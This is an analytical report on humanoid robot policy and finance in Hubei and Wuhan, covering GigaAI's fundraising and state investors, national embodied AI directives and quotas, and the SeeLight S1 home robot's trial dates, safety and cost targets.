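Dongzhi built 300 robots in 2025, and the first of them now work as guides in government settings, in commercial services, in factory inspection and at science exhibitions, according to Hubei Daily. A robot can do most of these jobs by walking, talking and looking around. Housework is harder because the robot also has to handle wet, soft and breakable things.

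It is less clear what happened to the joint laboratory and the city's 1 billion yuan fund. The innovation center's chairman was still calling for shared laboratories in November 2026, which suggests that Hubei's companies did not yet have enough.

### GigaAI's fundraising

GigaAI raised 1 billion yuan in March 2026, 1.5 billion in April and 1 billion in June, according to Dou. The April round took the company's valuation above 10 billion yuan. Chinese embodied AI companies as a whole raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026).

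| Money | Amount in yuan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei fund, target | 10 billion | Announced in July 2025 |
| Hubei fund, registered capital | 5 billion | Committed, with the amount invested unknown |
| Wuhan fund | 1 billion | Planned, possibly within the provincial total |
| Wuhan joint laboratory | Up to 60 million | Planned |
| Wuhan grant to a robot maker | Up to 1 million | Offered |
| GigaAI, March to June 2026 | 3.5 billion | Raised |
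| All Chinese embodied AI companies, January to June 2026 | 93.5 billion | Raised |

GigaAI alone raised the equivalent of 70% of the Hubei fund's registered capital. Even if the fund had invested all 5 billion yuan in those six months, it would have supplied only about 5% of the industry's financing. Hubei's money could matter a great deal to a small parts maker, but GigaAI could probably have paid for the S1 without it.

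Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, invested through a partnership before these rounds. If the partnership and the other investor that joined with it bought only new shares, the rise in registered capital recorded in late 2025 implies that together they received roughly 6% of the company. Later rounds have probably reduced that percentage.

The June investors included the car parts maker Wanxiang Qianchao, the China-Belgium Fund and Fosun RZ, according to Gasgoo's *Jijia Vision Secures Another 1 Billion Yuan in Financing*. A Singapore firm, which Gasgoo calls Lion City Capital and Dou calls Lion Partners Capital, also invested. GigaAI said it would spend the money on data, on its AI models and on robots for homes and industry. GigaAI's driving business serves more than 30 car makers and autonomous driving companies, according to Gasgoo. An investor like Wanxiang may care more about that business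 than about home robots, so it would be wrong to treat the 3.5 billion yuan as the S1's budget.

### Public shareholders in GigaAI

Gasgoo's *Raised 2.5 Billion Yuan in a Month* names Wuhan High-tech as an investor in the April round, but doesn't give its full name or the amount it invested. The investor is most likely the state-owned holding group of that name, which belongs to the Optics Valley administration. If so, the authority that runs the zone where GigaAI launched the S1 also owns part of GigaAI.

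Wuhan High-tech's stake in GigaAI is probably small. The April round raised 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation above 10 billion, so all its investors together bought less than 15% of the company. Wuhan High-tech shared the round with at least 11 others. An investment of 100 million yuan, for example, would have bought it less than 1%.

Wuhan was not the only place to invest public money in GigaAI. The April round also included Guiyang Financial Investment and Shandong Industrial Investment, which appear from their names to be state investors from a city in the south-west and a province on the east coast. Guozhong Capital, an existing shareholder that Gasgoo's *2 Billion Yuan, Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics* describes as state-backed, put in more money in June. It is therefore misleading to call the 3.5 billion yuan purely private money, but the public share is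 unknown.

Wuhan High-tech probably invested in a company that was already working in the city, rather than investing to attract one. GigaAI had agreed to build a data factory with the innovation center in October 2025, six months before the April round. However, the two sides could have discussed an investment earlier.

There is no record so far that the Hubei humanoid fund or Wuhan's 1 billion yuan fund has invested in GigaAI. There is also no record of a state shareholder in Hubei Giga World Robot Co, the robot business in Wuhan, or of a city grant to either company. This is weak evidence that no such support exists, because if the provincial fund invested through a smaller fund, only the smaller fund would be listed as a shareholder, and local governments don't always announce grants to individual companies.

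Non-cash help is better documented. GigaAI used the innovation center's mock homes, and China Daily's *OVC's 'Robot Brain' ranks second globally on RoboChallenge platform* (2026) credits the center and GigaAI with jointly developing GigaBrain-0.1, an open-source model for controlling robots. Together with the launch coverage, this makes it more plausible that the center contributed to the S1's AI. But the article first appeared on the website of Optics Valley, which has an interest in presenting the model as a local achievement.

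The first orders for the S1 could also involve public money. Dou reports about 100 orders, which sounds like many separate customers, while Gasgoo describes a single order for 100 robots, which would almost certainly come from an organisation. Neither names a buyer. The buyer could be a property company or a business partner, but Wuhan's purchasing policy would also allow the city to buy robots at this stage.

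A stock market listing could answer many of these questions, because a Hong Kong prospectus normally identifies a company's main shareholders and recent investors, and its accounts report government grants. Reports about GigaAI's plans to list have conflicted. The Standard's *Embodied AI startup GigaAI plans Hong Kong IPO at US3b valuation* cited a Bloomberg interview in which founder Huang Guan discussed the company's value, and reported that GigaAI might list as early as 2026 and wanted a valuation of US$3 billion in its next funding round, roughly twice the level it had passed in April. In July GigaAI said that reports of a 2026 listing had misread an interview with its founder, according to 东方财富网's *极佳视界回应IPO传闻* (2026). On 16 September, 可 (2026) reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO* that the company did plan to apply for a listing in Hong Kong, but gave no date.

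### Duplication and the risk of a bubble

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's national planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of which were start-ups or had come from other industries. Li said the country needed to prevent large numbers of very similar products from flooding the market and leaving less room for research.

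Local governments have contributed to this problem by setting similar goals. Beijing wants at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and production of more than 10,000 robots by 2027, according to 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) sets goals for the same year of 100 leading companies, 100 uses, 100 products and core output of more than 50 billion yuan. Shenzhen is aiming for output above 100 billion yuan by 2027, Xinhua reported. TechNode lists eight other places that had launched humanoid robot funds before Hubei, including Chengdu, Nanjing, Chongqing and the much smaller city of Shaoxing.

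When two cities pay people to record the same movements, the duplication is more wasteful than when they back rival robot makers, whose competition may produce better robots. The waste is greater if the cities record in incompatible formats. Beijing's plan includes a dataset of around ten million entries, about as many as Hubei's innovation center says it can collect in a year. Sharing the recordings would save money, but the Hubei center sells its data and so has a reason not to share.

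State investors also compete for the same companies. PsiBot, a start-up barely a year old, raised 2 billion yuan from backers that included China Development Bank Capital and public investors from Shanghai and Wuxi, according to Gasgoo. PsiBot is the English name of Lingchu Intelligence, one of the companies that founded Dongzhi in Wuhan. The city of Liuzhou instead shares a 660 million yuan fund for robot suppliers with the robot maker UBTech. Liuzhou's funds put in 360 million and UBTech the rest, according to Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese listed companies. Because UBTech has its own money at risk, it has a reason to avoid weak suppliers, though it may also prefer suppliers that are useful mainly to itself.

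The planning agency's warning does not seem to have discouraged investors. They put 93.5 billion yuan into 322 deals in the first half of 2026, an average of about 290 million each. The number of deals had a little more than doubled while the total rose fivefold, so the average deal had become much larger. Yicai attributes the boom to progress in large language models, hopes of stock market listings and policy support. Public money may thus increase total investment by more than its own amount, if private investors take it as a sign that the government will not let the industry fail.

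GigaAI's valuation depends heavily on future sales. At 10 billion yuan, it comes to about 9 million yuan for each of the 1,100 or so home and industrial robots covered by the orders and the Longsheng agreement, although GigaAI also earns money from its driving software. Rapid fundraising doesn't prove there is a bubble, because investors may be right that robots will soon be useful enough to justify the prices they pay.

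The main argument for spending early is that a new industry needs customers before its products are good. Joint motors, gear units and sensors become cheaper when made in large numbers, but a parts maker will hesitate to build a factory without orders. A city can place the first orders and accept robots that a private customer would send back. If several provinces do this at once, suppliers have more customers and do not depend on one robot maker. China's electric car industry developed with a similar mix of subsidies and rival local projects, which produced strong battery and parts suppliers but also many failed car makers and a long price war.

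This argument is fairly convincing for parts, because a motor factory in Hubei can sell to a robot maker in Shenzhen if its local customers go out of business. It is weaker for complete robots that only public bodies want. Dongzhi's robots are used as guides in government settings, but that demand could disappear if budgets tighten or visitors lose interest. Wuhan can do less to create a market for home robots than for robots used by public bodies. It can buy the first hundred or subsidise a trial, but lasting demand depends on families finding the robot useful enough to spend their own money on it.

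## How national instructions on embodied AI reach Hubei

Hubei's spending on humanoid robots is part of a national effort that has become more specific. In 2025 the central government named embodied AI as an industry worth developing. By June 2026 it was telling ten provinces, including Hubei, how many workplaces to open to robots and by when. The ministries issued that order two weeks after GigaAI launched the S1, and it focuses on factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops.

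### National policy before the launch

National policy on robots predates the current enthusiasm for embodied AI. Three central government bodies issued a robot industry plan for 2016–20, and MIIT published guidance on humanoid robots in 2023, according to a commentary on the news site Huanqiu, *补上具身智能发展短板* (2026). Embodied AI first appeared in the government work report in March 2025, on a short list of future industries to foster, with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. The premier delivers this report to the national legislature every year, and ministries and local governments take their main tasks from it. The 2025 report set no target for the number of robots, so provinces were largely free to decide how to respond.

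The State Council's broader "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 instructs ministries and provincial governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for adoption of "next-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Embodied intelligence gains traction in factories, homes and stores* (2026). Robots count as intelligent terminals, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Phones and cars count too, so China could reach 90% without any home robots. The policy does cover the home, since it lists smart home products alongside robots and includes care for older people among the uses of AI.

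The Communist Party adopted a proposal for the 2026–30 five-year plan in October 2025, and the legislature approved the full outline in March 2026. Embodied AI is one of the plan's six priority future industries, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026). Provinces write their own five-year plans to match the national one, so it influences them even where it sets no quota. The 2026 work report, also from March, repeated the call to develop embodied AI. In the accounts by Xinhua and Huanqiu, both documents present embodied AI as a source of economic growth, and neither account mentions an instruction about household robots.

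A document from the State Council's general office had also told local governments to open up places where companies could try new technology on a large scale. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) cited it when inviting companies to propose uses for robots in fields including elderly care and daily-life services. In early 2026, local officials who wanted to support a household robot could therefore cite plenty of policy, although none of it required them to support one.

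| Date | Document or event | Main instruction | Who has to act | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Government work report | Foster embodied AI as a future industry | Ministries and local governments | No specific instruction |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" policy | Spread intelligent devices and AI agents | Ministries and provinces | Among many consumer and care uses |
| October 2025 and March 2026 | Five-year plan, proposal and outline | Make embodied AI a source of growth | All levels of government | None reported |
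| March 2026 | Government work report | Develop embodied AI further | Ministries and local governments | None reported |
| 20 May 2026 | Launch of SeeLight S1 | | | |
| 3 June 2026, public on 9 June | MIIT and SASAC notice | Put robots to regular work by the end of the year | Ten provinces and central state enterprises | Not on the list of fields |
| 18 June 2026 | Commerce Ministry plan | Bring AI products to consumers | Eight ministries | Central to the plan |

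### The directive behind the launch coverage

Some reports on the S1 present it as part of a state-backed push without naming a policy. Several of them draw on a May 2026 article in Fast Company, an American business magazine. According to humanoid.guide's summary, the article linked the robot to demographic pressure and to a policy environment that favours practical uses of embodied AI, but the summary mentions no particular directive. The article's headline also makes a company's trial sound like a national one, and PulseAugur's *China deploys first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* repeats it almost word for word.

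It is therefore impossible to tell which policy Fast Company meant, or whether it meant a single policy. "AI Plus" is the best guess because it covers consumer products as well as factories, but the five-year plan would also fit. Fast Company can't have meant the June notice, which did not yet exist. Readers could still easily connect the notice with the home trial, because Chen and Liu's article about the trial appeared on 9 June, the day the notice became public.

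### What the June 2026 notice requires

The notice launched a "real-world training" campaign for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) dates the launch to 3 June, whereas Tian (2026), in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*, and Caixin Global's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) report that the ministries issued the notice on Tuesday 9 June. Xinhua reported on 9 June, in *实景实训行动启动* (2026), that its reporter had learned that day of a notice the ministries had issued "recently". Most likely the ministries signed the notice on 3 June and made it public six days later.

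By the end of 2026, the ministries want robots doing regular work in a first group of settings and more than 100 high-value uses across the country. The Chinese text quoted by Xinhua, and China Policy's translation of it, also call for the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Many English-language reports describe this as a goal of 10,000 robots in use, which is stricter. A ministry could declare the capacity goal met based on orders and production lines, before anyone had installed 10,000 robots.

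Even 10,000 working robots would be modest by the standards of Chinese production. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, and AgiBot alone reached 15,000 in June 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Many of the 2025 robots went to training centers and research laboratories. The difficult part of the goal is finding employers that will use the robots every day.

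The notice applies to Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan, and to centrally owned state enterprises. Other places with a suitable industry can choose to take part. MIIT's science and technology department explained in China Electronics News (2026) that the campaign would rely on the national pilot zones for applying AI. Wuhan has one of these zones, which probably explains why Hubei is on the list.

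Each of the ten provinces must choose at least 20 "real-world training spaces", and each participating state enterprise at least ten. A province's spaces must cover at least two of three fields: industry, services and special work such as emergency rescue. The spaces are actual places, although Trivium China calls them use cases. Shanghai's application form for the campaign gives workstations, service points and emergency sites as examples, and asks for clear requirements, high standardisation and economic viability.

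For each application, the organisation that will use the robots forms a consortium with a robot maker or service company, suppliers of parts and AI models, and researchers. That organisation opens its workplace, changes it as little as possible and supplies data about the job. The partners agree in advance what the robot should do, who will own the resulting technology and how they will share the benefits. Once the robot has trained on site, the organisation or an outside body tests its success rate, speed, safety, reliability and cost. If the results are good, the province or state enterprise should install the same system in similar workplaces.

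The planning form attached to the notice contains a worked example from a battery factory. Before a battery pack leaves the production line, a worker has to connect and disconnect test plugs that carry several hundred volts. A robot doing this job must identify the sockets, cables and plugs with at least 98% accuracy and position a plug to within half a millimetre. It has 15 seconds for each operation and must succeed at least 99% of the time. The factory in the example plans to use ten robots by November 2026. The form counts wheeled machines as humanoids, so the S1 would not be excluded because of its design.

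If every space used ten robots, the provinces' minimum of 200 spaces would account for only 2,000. The rest would have to come from state enterprises, repeat installations or provinces that far exceeded their quota. But the ten provinces could reach the national goal of 100 uses even if nearly half their spaces produced nothing worth copying.

The ministries also want better collision detection, limits on the force a robot can apply, emergency brakes and "black boxes" that record events before an accident. The notice encourages leasing and pay-per-use pricing, trials of robot insurance, and identity records like those the innovation center in Wuhan is preparing. Household robots need most of the safety features at least as much as factory robots do, so they could benefit from the campaign without taking part in it.

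The list of fields that MIIT's department published does not mention homes. The services it includes are catering, retail, and medical and convalescent care, though the list is open-ended. A care home could probably qualify. A family flat would fit badly because every flat has a different layout, so nobody can specify the working conditions in advance as a battery factory can. GigaAI's industrial robots are much better candidates, though the company's agreement with Longsheng Technology could help Jiangsu, where Longsheng is based, more than Hubei.

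### Hubei's plan and results

Hubei had to submit its plan by 30 June and a report on the results by 30 November. Neither document seems to be public, so it is unknown which workplaces the province chose, how many robots they received, or whether they included a home. The province may have sent its forms only to the ministries, which would normally publicise the most successful cases rather than complete lists.

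Plans from elsewhere suggest what Hubei may have done. Shanghai's application form requires companies to provide a budget, a timetable and measurable results, so the city can select from their proposals. Tianjin included the quota in its longer intelligent robot action plan for 2026–28, which sets targets of at least 20 training spaces and more than 100 demonstration uses by the end of 2028. The number of spaces matches the national minimum, but the deadline is two years after the national campaign ends. Tianjin may have chosen its spaces in 2026 and allowed more time to develop them, or it may have copied the number without trying to meet the national deadline.

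Hubei already had several projects it could put forward. Dongzhi's robots inspect factories, and HandX's have worked as hospital guides. By March 2026, staff in Wuhan were training a humanoid to make coffee, according to Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026). The innovation center's mock rooms are less suitable, because the campaign calls for real workplaces. Counting the center's nearly 30 scenarios would put Hubei over its quota but would not put any more robots to work.

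The short deadline also favoured existing projects. Provinces had only three weeks to submit plans after the notice became public. In that time an official could put an existing robot on the form, but could hardly find a factory, form a consortium and agree on who owns the data. If Hubei reports 20 successful sites, it will be important to know how many began before June.

Wuhan's published figures for its wider AI campaign mostly concern software. At a city meeting on 30 July, officials reported more than 500 use cases so far in 2026 and over 1,200 AI agents in use, according to Ma (2026) in Hubei Daily. These agents are programs that carry out tasks on computers, so the 500 cases do not show that Wuhan met its share of the robot quota.

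### The Commerce Ministry's plan for consumers

On 18 June the Ministry of Commerce and seven other ministries announced a plan to bring AI into "millions of households and millions of shops". Its 17 measures cover new products, subsidies, infrastructure and standards, according to Xu (2026), in *China plans to embed AI in consumer goods and services*. Robots are central to the plan, including humanoids, four-legged robots and machines for elderly care or companionship. Their uses include health monitoring, help with mobility and housework. The plan also covers AI phones, glasses, cars and smart homes, which the ministries will promote at trade shows and through a national campaign.

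The S1 fits this plan far better than it fits the MIIT notice, but Xu reports no quota for home robots, no named provinces and no deadline for a trial. Wuhan could use the plan to justify subsidising families who buy the S1, but it would not fall behind on a national target if it did nothing.

The two policies also deal with different problems. MIIT and SASAC can order state enterprises to open their factories, which gives robot makers early customers and useful data. The Commerce Ministry, by contrast, has to persuade households to buy robots. In its statement, the ministry justified the plan mainly as a new source of consumption growth. Elderly care is one of the uses the ministry hopes to sell, so the plan is weak evidence that older people's needs were the reason for supporting home robots.

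The policies could still reinforce each other, since household robots would benefit from cheaper parts and stronger safety standards. But skills will transfer less easily, because learning to plug in a battery cable 99 times out of 100 teaches a robot very little about folding a wet sheet.

### Whether policy prompted the robot

GigaAI launched the S1 on 20 May, 14 days before the earlier date for the MIIT notice and 29 days before the Commerce Ministry's announcement, so neither document can have prompted the project.

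There is no evidence that GigaAI or its partners heard about a draft before it was published, though they might have, especially since the innovation center's chief operating officer sits on MIIT's standards committee for humanoid robots. Even if they had, it would explain only the date of the launch, because GigaAI had already been working with the center for seven months, and developing a household robot takes longer than the few weeks between a leaked draft and its publication.

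Earlier policy is a more plausible influence. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes a familiar pattern in which the central government encourages local experiments and provinces respond by investing in local companies. Hubei's actions partly fit this pattern. Optics Valley signed the agreement for its innovation center on 29 March 2025, just over three weeks after the work report that mentioned embodied AI. Wuhan's action plan and the provincial fund followed within four months.

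But the center's founding partners had set up Dongzhi about a month before they signed, so their plans were probably under way before the premier spoke. MIIT's 2023 humanoid guidance might have influenced them, or they might have seen a commercial opportunity. "AI Plus" came after both the Wuhan plan and the provincial fund, so it cannot have caused either. "AI Plus" and a national pilot for elderly-care robots that began in 2025 could each have encouraged GigaAI's later agreement with the center.

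There are also good commercial explanations for the S1. Robot makers need recordings from real homes because, unlike chatbot developers, they have no large supply of examples online. In AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*, an engineer at X Square Robot, another Chinese company testing robots in homes, said that data from unfamiliar places helped its robots improve. X Square had announced in April that it would put its robots in real households by late May, according to Caixin Global. GigaAI's launch on 20 May may have been more a response to X Square's timetable than to ministry instructions.

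On this evidence, national policy better explains why Wuhan welcomed a humanoid robot company than why GigaAI built a robot for the home. Without the policy, GigaAI might have developed the S1 in another city, or later and with less help. Stronger evidence of a state instruction would be a grant contract that specified a household robot, or an official record of a request for GigaAI to build one, but neither has been found.

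### From a general instruction to a local project

Lower-level officials have to turn a line in a work report into something they can fund and count before it reaches a robot company. Shanghai is an unusually clear example. The city issued an embodied AI plan in 2025, and in February 2026 its Minhang district published measures to carry it out. A company that develops and sells a new core component can recover up to 30% of its research spending, to a maximum of 30 million yuan. The district also pays up to 30% of a company's computing costs, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year. Wuhan's grants are much smaller, with a limit of 1 million yuan.

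Numerical targets make this process faster because it is easier to check whether a province has named 20 workplaces than to judge whether a city has "fostered" an industry. MIIT's department wrote that provincial authorities would keep lists of projects and review them regularly. The ministries promised to favour successful regions in later policies, standards and projects, so meeting one target improves a region's chance of national support for its next project.

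Wuhan has its own version of this system. According to *武汉面向全市征集AI+教育解决方案* (Ma and Wu, 2026), the city made 2026 its year for applying AI in different industries and organised the work in two-month cycles under pairs of group leaders. In March its economy and education bureaus jointly asked companies for AI products for schools, including teaching robots. Short cycles keep a policy from being forgotten, but they also favour products that a company can demonstrate in two months. They suit a household robot poorly because it needs years of testing.

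Competition between cities also gives them a reason to support robots, even when no ministry has ordered it. Shanghai aims to have 100,000 humanoids in its factories by 2030, according to Xinhua, ten times the figure in the national notice. Chongqing is not one of the ten provinces and cities in the campaign, but its economy and information technology commission (2026) was already collecting ideas in January for a third round of embodied AI projects, including elderly care. Ma compares Wuhan's AI industry with those of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and concludes that it is smaller but growing by more than 30% a year.

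Officials' careers may also matter, though the best-known research concerns economic performance in general. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu challenged this in a 2012 study of the Party's Central Committee, which found that officials rose through connections to top leaders and success in collecting revenue, not through growth. Under either finding, officials have reason to want a new industry, whether for its growth, its taxes or the chance to show loyalty to a national priority. Neither study shows that anyone in Hubei has been promoted because of humanoid robots.

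The economic case for early public orders also applies to workplaces. Robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few employers want to go first, according to Trivium China. Shao Hao, director of a robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that six months was a short time but that a concentrated effort could help companies agree on workable designs sooner.

### Quotas and showpieces

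The same pressure can produce robots built mainly to be shown to visitors and mentioned in reports. Zhou Aimin of East China Normal University told Xinhua in July 2026 that most humanoids are still in research displays and theme-park shows. Chen, Ni and Peng (2026) begin their Hubei Daily report on Dongzhi's factory with five robots dancing to music, and note that the line met its production target for 2025. Production targets reward a factory for finishing robots, regardless of how buyers use them. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese robot makers had thousands of orders from government and business, but that some experts thought demand was lagging behind production capacity.

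The problem is clearest at the training grounds where robots practise tasks. *具身智能训练场研究报告*, published in August 2026 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and two partners, described a national rush to build them. Many had copied one another's tasks, produced less data than planned and found no lasting way to earn money. The data was also too uniform and was not shared well between organisations. These findings are more credible because one of the partners, Humanoid Robot (Shanghai), is a robotics company criticising its own industry.

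MIIT wants shared training spaces partly to prevent this waste. *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) reports that an official from the ministry's science and technology department argued that common venues would avoid duplicate scenes and save resources. Yet requiring at least 20 spaces in every province could easily have the opposite effect. If ten provinces all choose a battery line, a warehouse and a pharmacy, they will reach 200 spaces with far fewer than 200 different jobs. Some repetition is useful, since a robot that works in one warehouse may fail in another, but only if the provinces compare their results.

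The strict figures in the planning form offer some protection against showpieces, because a robot built only to dance cannot do a job such as plugging in a high-voltage cable. There are also signs of real demand. Industrial purchases of embodied AI robots more than tripled in the first five months of 2026, according to tax data cited by Xinhua, though these purchases came before the ministries' notice and so were not a result of it. MERICS quotes UBTech's founder as saying that factory humanoids are half as efficient as people, but Caixin Global reports that some of ROBOTERA's robots have reached 85% of human efficiency in parcel centers.

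The design's main weakness is that an employer may test its own robots. A state enterprise that must show its ministry ten successful sites has little reason to report that three failed. The notice allows outside testing, and requiring it would be a simple improvement. Hubei could also publish the success rate, running costs and hours worked at each of its 20 sites, and check those figures again a year later, when the robots would no longer count towards a deadline.

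## Zhu Zheng's account of trials, price and safety

No ministry had set a date for putting robots into family homes, so the S1's timetable comes from GigaAI, as do its price target and safety promises. Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, set out a first version the day after the launch, but within three weeks he gave a much earlier date for the family trial.

### What Zhu told Changjiang Daily

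The Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily published Zhu's remarks on 21 May 2026. The South China Morning Post reported them in English, and tech360.tv, a Singapore site that uses AI to condense news, rewrote the Post's report. The tech360.tv version is third-hand, so a small change of wording at any stage could have altered a date or presented a cost as a price.

According to this version, GigaAI would first place 100 S1 robots in housing for employees of high-tech industries, starting in late May. Families in Wuhan would then test the robot for free, as early as the first half of 2027, with a focus on homes with older people, children or pets. GigaAI also aimed to halve the cost of the S1's hardware by June 2027, to below US$14,700, or about 100,000 yuan. Zhu expected significant breakthroughs by 2028 in selling household robots and in the AI models that control them. He didn't define a breakthrough,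 so this forecast will be much harder to check than the price target.

Other English reports give similar dates. According to humanoid.guide, the first robots would go to "employees' homes", which sounds like the homes of GigaAI's own staff, while eWeek describes employee housing linked to high-tech industrial zones. These reports are probably all based on the same interview, so they don't confirm one another.

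Changjiang Daily is the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Wuhan committee. It is a good guide to what the city and a local company want people to hear, but it is unlikely to report doubts about a project the city supports. However, Zhu promised free robots to Wuhan families in a newspaper that Wuhan's officials read, and GigaAI would find it awkward to break that promise. So the dates were probably serious plans, whether or not they were realistic.

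### Conflicting dates for the trial

By early June the family trial had moved to the third quarter of 2026. A reporter for the state-run China News Service visited a flat in Optics Valley on 5 June, and the article, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (Wu, 2026), reported 100 free places for families in that quarter.

| Account | First robots | Free trial with families |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu on 21 May, in tech360.tv's version | 100 in workers' housing from late May | First half of 2027 |
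| Wu, 6 June | 100 already in a residential community | Third quarter of 2026, with 100 places |
| Shen and Du, 7 June | 100 already in "household testing" | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Chen and Liu, 9 June | Not mentioned | Third quarter of 2026, with 100 robots |
| Dou, 15 June | About 100 orders, with mass delivery from the third quarter | Not mentioned |
| GigaAI's own text, 25 August | At work in a Wuhan housing complex | Not mentioned |

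The new date was between three months and a year earlier than the old one. It is also better supported, because Zhu gave it directly to Shen and Du. The 2027 date may have been an error in a retelling, or GigaAI may have decided to go faster. It had some reason to hurry because X Square was preparing its own home trial and more than 2,000 people had written to GigaAI asking to take part. GigaAI could also have planned a first hundred families in 2026 and a wider trial in 2027, but none of these reports describes two stages.

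The claim that the robots had already entered homes grew stronger as it spread. Wu wrote that the first 100 had moved into a *shequ*, a residential community, for large-scale testing, and described one flat of 150 square metres. Shen and Du, who relied on the China News Service report, shortened this to "household testing". eWeek then opened its article by saying that GigaAI had deployed the robots "into household environments", and mentioned only later that they were working in model homes. So in early June GigaAI probably had robots in a housing complex and was demonstrating two of them in a furnished flat. None of these reports describes anyone living with a robot.

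The robots for workers' housing, the free places for families and the orders also each number 100. These could be 300 separate machines or the same 100 counted three times. For example, if the operator of the workers' housing placed the order, the first fleet and the orders would be the same robots.

### What had happened by December 2026

The clearest later evidence is GigaAI's August promotional text, which 中华网 published. In it, GigaAI names the community where the S1 had started work as Guanggu Zhiyu (光谷之寓, roughly "Optics Valley Residence"), which is probably the workers' housing in Zhu's original plan. GigaAI also calls SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes, but gives no figures to support this.

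Other companies have at least as good a claim. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) reported in March that customers in the city could already hire a professional cleaner who arrived with a robot. In one customer's home, the robot sorted scattered shoes, tidied tabletops and cleared away toys. A Shanghai company, 未来不远 (Weilai Buyuan), rents out home robots. Its co-founder said in July that more than 500 households were paying to use them, according to Yicai's *机器人进家：理想是“管家”，现实落地先陪娃* (Hu, 2026). That figure is also a company's claim, but it is five times the size of GigaAI's first fleet and counts paying customers.

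It is unclear whether GigaAI's family trial began in the third quarter. There is no clear record of a family receiving an S1, of trial results, or of the planned S2 going on sale. A delay is more likely than a small trial that went unnoticed, though the evidence is weak. GigaAI had publicised its plans heavily and was preparing to list on a stock exchange, so it had good reason to announce a success.

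In August GigaAI also agreed to work with Red Star Macalline, a national chain of furniture malls. The partners plan to try using robots to greet and guide shoppers and patrol the malls, and may open shops where visitors can see the S1. GigaAI calls furniture malls the transfer station closest to the home, since they consist largely of furnished showrooms. Greeting shoppers is much easier than cleaning a bathroom, and the malls could give GigaAI income and publicity while the robot learns.

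Others in the industry also recommend starting outside the home. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, told a conference in Wuzhen in November that the home was the end point for embodied AI, not its starting point, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (Gong, 2026) in the overseas edition of People's Daily. Huang considered it more realistic to improve robots first in hotels and serviced apartments, where they can repeat complex jobs often and send back data. If GigaAI has postponed its family trial, that would be consistent with this advice.

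### SeeLight S2

GigaAI had planned to release the S2 in the third quarter as well. Zhu told Wu that the next version's base would be 60% smaller by volume, its battery would last 70% longer and its operating range would be 40% larger. It would be able to clean windows and fetch objects from a height of 2.2 metres. Wu doesn't name the S2, but these figures match the improvements Zhu described to Shen and Du.

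The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, takes up just under a square metre of floor and runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge. A 70% improvement would let the new robot run for more than 13 hours. The base would be about a quarter narrower if GigaAI shrank it equally in every direction, or more than a third narrower if its height stayed the same. Either change would help in a small kitchen.

However, a narrower base makes a robot easier to tip over. A wheeled robot at rest stays upright only while the combined centre of gravity of the robot and its load is above the area between its wheels. When the robot reaches out to take a heavy dish from a high shelf, that centre moves outwards, and a smaller base leaves less room for it to move. Placing a heavy battery low in the robot would help, but the battery has to fit into the smaller base.

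The S2 might explain a delay to the family trial, because GigaAI would have had little reason to place 100 S1 robots with families just before replacing them. A trial of the S1 would also establish less about the S2's safety, because a robot with a different base and arms would need its own tests for tipping and collisions.

### What the 100,000 yuan target covers

If 100,000 yuan is half the present figure, the S1's hardware now costs about 200,000 yuan. The 100 robots for a free trial would then cost 20 million yuan, less than 1% of the 3.5 billion that GigaAI raised between March and June, so GigaAI can easily afford to lend them out. Selling them to families is harder. Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, told Wu that the cost was still too high for ordinary households.

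Reports differ on whether the target is a cost or a price. tech360.tv uses both words in the same sentence. According to humanoid.guide, which cites Fast Company, the robot should reach shops in June 2027 at about $15,000. The target is more likely a production cost, because Zhu was talking about hardware and Shang also spoke of the cost per machine.

The difference could amount to tens of thousands of yuan. If GigaAI built the robot for 100,000 yuan and kept 30% of the selling price to pay for software, delivery, repairs and profit, it would have to charge about 143,000 yuan. Chen and Liu report that people in the company's own survey considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable. To sell the robot for 100,000 yuan with the same margin, GigaAI would have to build it for 70,000.

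The cost of a massage robot's arm suggests how difficult that would be. Staff selling the robot at the Wuzhen conference's exhibition told Gong that one six-jointed therapy arm cost 30,000 yuan to make. Two arms at that price would use up 60% of GigaAI's target, before the cost of a base, cameras, a computer or a battery. A household arm doesn't need to press on a person's back for hours, so it could be cheaper, but it needs a hand and a longer reach.

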